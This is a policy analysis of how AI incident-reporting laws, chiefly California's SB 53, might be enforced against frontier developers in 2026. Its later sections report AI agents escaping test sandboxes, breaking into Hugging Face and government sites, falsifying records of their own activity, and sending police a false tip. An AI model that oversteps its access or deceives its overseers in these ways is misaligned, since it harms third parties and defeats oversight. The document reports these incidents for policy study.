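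*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full White House statement and notes that it does not explain how the government would punish a company that stayed silent. The statement cites no statute, so a company that ignored it would not have broken any law it named. It also does not define "incident" or set a deadline beyond "immediately". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The statement is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it would cover a false visa application, which would not meet any of California's four definitions of an incident.

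Six days later the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. An executive order of June 2026 had already ruled out any mandatory federal license for AI models, according to *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The task force therefore cannot withhold a permit from a company that fails to report.

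California might end up supplying the penalty that Michael's system lacks. If the system produced a written standard strict enough for Cal OES to accept in place of its own reporting rule, a developer that chose to follow the standard and then hid an incident would violate SB 53.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 30, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went out of control.

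On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations. Those organizations could be a valuable source because evaluators may hold records of an incident that the developer cannot delete.

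Since October 14, an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who conceals an incident covered by the FTC's demands could face the same obstruction charge as Joseph Sullivan of Uber, who was convicted. The FTC has not published the demands, so outsiders cannot tell whether they also cover later incidents, as its demand to Uber did.

The inquiry could also lead to a reporting duty with a stronger penalty than California's. If the FTC finds deception, it usually imposes an order governing the company's future conduct. Each violation of an order can cost more than $50,000, and a continuing failure counts as a new violation every day. If an order required incident reports, as Facebook's does, a developer that withheld a report for a year could owe more than $18 million.

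Whether the FTC uses these powers depends largely on its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the White House task force. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review investigations begun under Joe Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, under Ferguson, the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users generate fake product reviews. It said the original complaint had not met the legal standard and the order burdened innovation. Ten months later Ferguson was demanding documents from the two best-known AI companies, after incidents that had embarrassed the government. The inquiry had not produced a public complaint by early December 2026.

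### Cases the federal government dropped

Other cases since 2025 suggest how willing federal agencies are to pursue large companies. In August 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen reported that agencies had dropped or paused about a third of the federal investigations and lawsuits that technology companies faced when Trump took office roughly six months earlier. It compiled its list of cases from public records and press reports. Across all industries it counted 165 companies whose cases had been dropped or paused, about a quarter of them in technology.

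Public Citizen's count includes cryptocurrency firms, which have good relations with the administration but otherwise little in common with AI developers. The count can't include confidential investigations, and it isn't compared with the number of cases earlier presidents dropped on taking office. Public Citizen also campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has reason to count generously. Even so, a third of the cases in six months is a lot for agencies that normally take years to finish one.

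The government has usually explained these decisions as changes of policy. When the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, it said it wanted to reform its approach to the industry and was not judging the merits of the case. In May the head of the Justice Department's criminal division told prosecutors that excessive enforcement against companies harms American interests. He also told them to appoint outside monitors only when necessary and to consider ending existing monitorships early. With fewer monitors, an incident that a company had concealed would be less likely to be noticed.

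The department's merger cases raised suspicions of political influence. In June 2025, shortly before trial, it settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, another maker of computer networking equipment. It then fired two senior antitrust officials for insubordination. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that politically connected lobbyists had overridden the department's lawyers.

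Federal agencies did continue several cases that earlier administrations had begun against the largest companies. In April 2025 the FTC took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, a case begun under Trump's first administration, and lost that November. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's accusation, first brought under Biden, that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent. Of that, $1.5 billion was for refunds and $1 billion was a penalty. The penalty was 0.16% of Amazon's 2024 revenue, a smaller share than GM, Toyota or Boeing paid to prosecutors.

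In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as its main link to the White House group, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The task force could make it easier to bring a fraud or obstruction case against a developer. But because of that link, prosecutors will be working beside officials who are negotiating voluntary commitments with the same companies.

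### What the states have to work with

In February 2026 Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) gives no figures for staff or budget. The legislature was considering a bill to require such a program. The only public estimate for SB 53 itself is still the few hundred thousand dollars a year that legislative analysts suggested in 2025.

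The office had shown it could move quickly when harm was visible. In January 2026 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people without their consent. A month later Bonta said the company had deflected responsibility and still allowed some of this content for paying subscribers. xAI said it had added measures to block such requests. Bonta didn't need an informant because thousands of people could see the images online. He would probably need one to learn of an unreported loss of control inside a company. By October his office had also subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of its cyberattacks.

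Attorneys general compensate for small staffs by working together. All 50 joined the settlement with Uber, and coalitions of states, often with private law firms, won more than $50 billion from the makers and sellers of opioids. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, told Reuters that AI and social media would be a bigger fight than opioids. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, interprets these suits as a new willingness to act quickly against AI developers. The opioid cases, however, took most of a decade, and their evidence included a very large number of deaths.

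These coalitions depend on laws that every state has. Other states cannot use their own legal powers to support a case under SB 53, and its cap on fines would still apply. The general consumer law allows penalties of $2,500 a violation, so a deception that affected a million Californians could in theory bring a penalty of $2.5 billion, although a court would be unlikely to award that much. An attorney general with only a few AI specialists has good reason to assign them to the consumer case.

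## How far governments came to depend on AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started an argument about whether the company was too large to fail. She said in a public interview on November 5 that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data center chips. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if the borrower could not. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

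Friar retreated the same evening, saying the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had already promised "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, adding, "If one fails, others will take its place" (Briefly's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). Unnamed officials then said a backstop was not being considered (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

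OpenAI had already asked for something similar in writing. In March 2025 it urged the White House to offer tax credits and loans to companies building AI infrastructure. Nine days before Friar's interview, it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to support manufacturers, including makers of power grid components, with grants, loans or loan guarantees. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, observed that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not for the industry as a whole. In a November letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to say by December 1 whether any official had discussed a backstop with AI companies or drawn up a plan for one. By late January Sacks had not replied.

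In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that OpenAI wanted a bailout. He thinks the company gains more from the impression that it could get one, which reassures investors and makes officials hesitate to withdraw their support. An impression could also protect a company from punishment, as predictions of disaster did for HSBC. But Friar's remark forced the White House to publicly rule out a rescue.

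### What the economy would lose

Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The effect on the economy is much smaller, because imported equipment does not count toward American output. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimated that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year.

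In the same model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. That would be a painful slowdown but not a recession. The stock market is more exposed, because seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

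Furman warns that this is only one model. On a companion page in *What If?*, he lists the financial system among the model's weak points and notes that the model can understate effects. His estimate therefore covers the end of an investment boom but not a credit crisis in which lenders also fail.

Businesses would also lose a tool they use, but few rely on it heavily yet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity were still small. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, and use was growing fast.

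### Debt that rests on a few customers

Developers such as OpenAI own few of the data centers they use. They promise to buy computing power from cloud companies, which build or lease the data centers, often with borrowed money. According to Warren's letter, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for it. OpenAI's revenue was running at $20 billion a year.

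The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that American data center projects will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. In 2026, the capital spending of five large technology companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so lenders have to provide more of the money. Repayment depends on a few tenants continuing to pay for the buildings.

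The Federal Reserve first looked closely at borrowing tied to advanced computing in November 2026. It found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of this debt by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This debt made up about 31% of the year's borrowing by financially strong companies outside the finance industry. Seven technology companies also had more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt.

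That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of it consists of the companies' own future leases and orders. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt it from the companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or some $120 billion. But one company's failure could still spread to others through these guarantees. Under the largest, the chipmaker Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion on a data center campus in Ohio if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying.

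The biggest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and electric utilities. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. In May 2026 the New York Fed (2026) asked a panel of financial experts where the borrowing was "actually sitting". In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but found that recent market turbulence had spread little. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is. In one such deal, Nvidia promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Nvidia's chips.

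A developer's failure would therefore matter mostly because of its effect on lenders and suppliers. Rivals could take over its customers and perhaps its computers, but Oracle and other partners would still owe money on buildings they had built for it. In a Fortune commentary, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026) warns that a failure could spread this way. In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, the investment writer Patrick Feeley (2026) expects Washington to end up carrying the lenders' risk. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a bailout. The government could rescue the lenders and still punish the developer.

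### Whether a fine could cause any of this

OpenAI reported a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025, or about $75 million a day. The table compares that daily loss with several fines, calculated for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

| Fine | Amount | Time for OpenAI to lose as much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | 19 minutes |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat | $3 million | 58 minutes |
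| Same share of revenue as GM paid prosecutors in 2015 | $120 million | A day and a half |
| EU AI Act, maximum | $600 million | 8 days |
| Same share of revenue as Facebook paid in 2019 | $1.8 billion | 24 days |

Investors were already covering losses far larger than any of these fines. The largest fine is about 1% of what OpenAI had promised to spend each year, an average of $175 billion. A fine for a missed report seems very unlikely to bankrupt a company in this position, let alone its lenders, unless the company was about to fail anyway.

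OpenAI is more vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence, because it has to keep raising money and lenders can withdraw without a regulator acting. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. News of a concealed loss of control might frighten investors far more than the resulting fine. Prosecutors could reasonably worry about collateral consequences before seeking an order to withdraw a model, but that is no reason to spare a developer a fine.

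### Lobbying and election money

Companies can also protect themselves by influencing the people who write the rules. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending was larger. Leading the Future, the fund that lobbied New York's governor over the RAISE Act, raised $125 million in 2025, which is 125 times SB 53's maximum fine. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in early 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

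The fund's backers say they want one national set of rules because differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Anthropic disagrees with much of this. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor safeguards on AI, arguing that companies building the technology have a responsibility to help make sure it serves the public. Industry money is therefore going to both sides of the debate over regulation.

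The two companies also took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This protection would have applied even if a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, but not if the developer caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill included no way to enforce it.

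OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. It also said it hoped state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a competing bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and created an incident reporting system. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind usually does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and Illinois enacted SB 315 instead later in the year.

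Fear of lawsuits is one reason to hide an incident, so a developer that the bill protected from lawsuits would have gained less from silence. But lawsuits also uncover evidence, as in the GM and Tesla cases, and they can cost far more than the $1 million fine. Without liability, a company would have had little to lose if someone discovered that it had stayed silent.

None of this proves that the money has affected enforcement, since most of it goes toward legislation and elections.

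### The Defense Department turns on Anthropic

The military had begun to buy from the same companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it gave its staff of about three million access to Google's Gemini model through an internal website. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model available on the department's classified networks, through the software company Palantir.

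In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. His department threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. A few months earlier, OpenAI had suggested to the White House that the same Act could provide loan guarantees.

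Anthropic did not give in. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably retaliating against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

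These events are strong evidence that the government is willing to harm a large AI developer. The administration acted within hours of its deadline and went much further than any fine for a missed report would. It had a replacement that night, when OpenAI announced its own agreement for the classified networks. The threat to Anthropic's business did not bring down the financial system, and the company's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April.

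The government could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran hours after his order. By mid-April the White House chief of staff was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive about the company's new model, Mythos. In September Anthropic's head signed the White House Accord beside the president. Having a model the government wanted probably gave Anthropic more protection than its size did.

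The dispute is also weak evidence of how the government would treat a developer that hid an incident. The government punished Anthropic for refusing its demands as a customer. A missed report would give the military no comparable reason to act, and the government might be more lenient with a developer that gave the Defense Department everything it wanted. SB 53 would be enforced by California officials, who do not buy weapons.

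### Voters and competitors

In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Leicht thinks a bailout would be so unpopular that it could hurt the White House that delivered it, and notes that some prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, already oppose the industry. Brian Judge (2026), who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that AI is even less popular than Wall Street was in 2007.

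Public opinion matters most to elected state attorneys general, because suing an unpopular company carries little political risk, even if the company is rich. But broad support for regulation may not help enforce reporting laws, because voters are unlikely to notice that a confidential report is missing.

Competition also weakens a company's claim that the country cannot do without it. Sacks's argument implies that a government could let any single developer fail, and the Defense Department's quick move to OpenAI supports this. But Leicht finds it hard to see how the other developers could survive OpenAI's collapse, because it has so many partners and investors so clearly see it as representing the whole industry. Customers can move to a competitor if one company breaks the law, but moving is harder if investors abandon all the companies at once.

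### The comparison with 2008

The banks that governments rescued in 2008 had also made large commitments outside their balance sheets, and it was hard to tell who would bear the losses. The debts are similar in size. In 2007, Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit. The Federal Reserve now puts outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, not counting private loans. In its survey of 23 financial market contacts in autumn 2026, 87% named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

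However, a bank borrows from people who can demand their money back at once, so rumors of trouble can destroy it in days and spread to other banks. Its failure can also stop businesses from paying their staff. An AI developer has no depositors, and much of its money comes from shareholders, who cannot withdraw it and who take the first losses. Many of the data centers that would lose their tenant if it failed have not been built yet, and others could find new uses, as Leicht argues. But data center chips are worse collateral than houses, because they lose most of their value within a few years.

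Governments also rescue companies for political reasons. Leicht compares OpenAI with the American carmakers, which had many workers in politically important states when the government rescued them in 2008 and 2009, and with Lockheed, a military supplier rescued in 1971. OpenAI has few employees, so the case for rescuing it would have to rest on its strategic importance. Leicht doubts that this argument would still be convincing after a crash, because investors would have just decided that AI was worth less than they had thought.

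The parallel with HSBC is weakest on punishment. HSBC might have lost its charter if convicted, but an AI developer has no charter to lose, and a fine under SB 53 involves no conviction. California could impose the largest fine the law allows without automatically threatening the company's survival.

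## The AI incidents of 2026 and the duty that did not apply

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, and the group alleged that it had done so without safeguards that its own rules required. The complaint relied on the part of SB 53 that obliges a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, not on the duty to report incidents.

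OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with a "high" cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had concluded from tests and the judgment of in-house experts that this model lacked that ability.

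OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it uses proxy tests because it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not find the wording ambiguous.

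The text of SB 53 in the AGORA database gives each side some support. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, but the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a court could find a violation even if OpenAI had sincerely misread its own framework. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, because violations of them are harder to prove.

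California's attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Neither the office nor OpenAI appears to have announced an outcome. The Midas Project could make its case because SB 53 requires developers to publish both their frameworks and a report on each new model. Incident reports are confidential, so an outside group could not catch a missing one by comparing documents.

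### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. They took about 17,600 actions, entered part of the company's live systems and reached accounts on several other online services, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a legislative hearing. One of the models was already on sale and another was unreleased. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 AI agents (running copies of a model that act without supervision) took part. No deaths, injuries or very large financial losses are known to have resulted.

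Two Assembly committees held the hearing on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the homeland security division of Cal OES, told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had told the European Commission about the same attack before it told the public.

### Why it did not count

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the attack caused far less than they require. The loss-of-control clause would otherwise cover the attack, but it requires a death or an injury. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as sources of catastrophic risk. But nobody has suggested that Hugging Face's losses came close to the law's $1 billion threshold, even though stolen data could count toward it as intangible property.

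The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is harder to rule out because it requires no harm. Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified some records of their own activity, which looks like this kind of deception.

*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may overstate the exclusion, because OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The attorney general would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could answer that its agents were only looking for test answers.

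Cal OES may not have had the evidence for this argument, because Snow spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their findings. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left out deception when it summarized the reporting duty for the hearing, mentioning only death, injury and damage above $1 billion. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, still said it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had met the threshold.

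If the deception clause did apply, OpenAI missed the deadline. It publicly connected the attack to its own models on July 21, so its 15 days would have run out by August 5 at the latest. But the definition is loose enough that a state agency and a senior legislator disagree about whether it covers the best-known AI incident of the year. A prosecutor who sued over the incident would first have to convince a court that it does.

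Under Cal OES's reading of the law, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California, so there was no violation for officials to overlook out of fear of harming a large company. By contrast, the banks and carmakers that escaped conviction had broken laws that covered what they did. Scott Wiener believes the reporting duty in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would have covered the attack. The version of SB 53 from before legislators narrowed it in the summer of 2025 would probably have covered it too.

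### Doubts about compliance

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan told the committees it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she added, according to Mission Local. If Cal OES had received no reports, that could mean either that companies had nothing to report under such a high threshold or that they were ignoring the duty.

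A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving AI companies. That is a fair point about ordinary break-ins, since other laws cover them and a small office that had to read about them all might miss the incident that mattered. But an AI company's own models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which is close to the danger legislators had in mind when they included loss of control in SB 53's definition.

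Governor Newsom's spokesperson also defended SB 53 by saying that legislators had designed it to change as threats evolved. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. But the department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that depends on the legislature.

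The privacy committee held its own review of SB 53 on October 27. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who testified to lawmakers that month, has since said that the law "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

### How the public found out

Without a duty to report, the public depended on victims, journalists, foreign governments and the companies themselves to learn about incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. The day before that announcement, OpenAI had disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code.

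Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 logs of its own earlier tests, Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told the August hearing. In three cases, somebody had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organizations, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. She said no customer data was affected, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic halted its testing, notified the organizations, asked an outside group to review the cases, and made them public on July 30.

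SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so even a much broader definition of an incident would not have required Anthropic to report before it searched its logs. It searched them because OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed. The three cases amount to one in every 47,000 logs, which suggests that a company that keeps records but does not search them could easily, and in good faith, remain unaware of such cases.

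Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. In July, KQED had listed Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers that had not revealed any containment failures, and warned that this did not mean there had been none. Meta's announcement within weeks showed that the warning was correct in its case.

Other incidents took months to become public. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. On September 23, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI had breached an Australian government site in June and said he had called Altman to express "extreme concern" (Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). Two days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported on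 an OpenAI disclosure that also covered American government websites.

In a smaller incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company acknowledged this on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip went to spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was about four times as long as SB 53 allows, but a false tip falls outside all four of the law's definitions of a reportable incident.

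| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Early September | Reuters |
| OpenAI breaches an Australian government site | June | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | October | Anthropic |

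In the incident that surfaced within days, the victim was an AI company whose staff could recognize and analyze the attack. The others took two to four months to surface. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the table leaves out any incident that nobody has found. Still, technology companies are probably the victims best able to speed up disclosure, and a police department or a small website cannot be expected to recognize an AI agent.

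### The investigators' limits

The fullest account of the Hugging Face attack came from METR and Redwood Research, which published a report in late August after OpenAI gave them access to its records. They established how many agents were involved, how the agents cooperated and that some had falsified records. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order such an investigation, so OpenAI could decide whether to allow it and on what terms.

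The terms limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, also traces the behavior behind the attack to May, citing the company's technical report. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. They also agreed not to examine whether the company had responded appropriately to what it knew, and when it knew it.

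Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organizational failures. He thought the company had seen warning signs and "continued business as usual". If he is right, the events of May matter a great deal, because under a law whose reporting deadline runs from discovery, whether OpenAI had broken the law would depend on when it first understood the problem. An official with a subpoena would start by asking when that was, a question OpenAI had ruled out. Attorney General Rob Bonta has the power to ask it, and his office announced an investigation of the attack.

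OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in. No law required it to, and most companies in earlier scandals let outsiders examine their records only after a court or prosecutor became involved. But the arrangement is a poor substitute for an authority that can choose its own questions.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had fought SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

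OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defined such incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The monitoring requirement would make it harder for a developer to remain unaware of such incidents. Banks have a similar duty, and TD Bank's guilty plea was based partly on its failure to monitor transactions. But OpenAI's definition would not cover the false police tip or a model that deceived only its own developer.

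The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and lawmakers had still not amended SB 53 when they returned in December. OpenAI did not commit to monitoring models during training if the change failed.

Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI can afford staff, monitoring technology and review committees that a newer competitor might not. The company said that its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research at great cost. A year earlier, it had itself argued against state rules on these grounds, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams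 often could not. Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

His objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. Any company able to train a frontier model can afford to write the short report that SB 53 requires, while monitoring every training run is expensive for anyone. But SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds exempt a typical startup, and a monitoring rule limited to the same companies would exempt it too. The objection would become stronger if legislators lowered those thresholds, as some now propose.

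### Auditors first, then a wider duty

Newsom signed two bills on September 9 that begin to create an AI auditing system. SB 813 sets out how the state will designate independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a public agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from covered work after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)).

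OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still being developed. Neither law changes what developers have to report. The laws might eventually help the state find unreported incidents, but only if another law makes developers hire the auditors.

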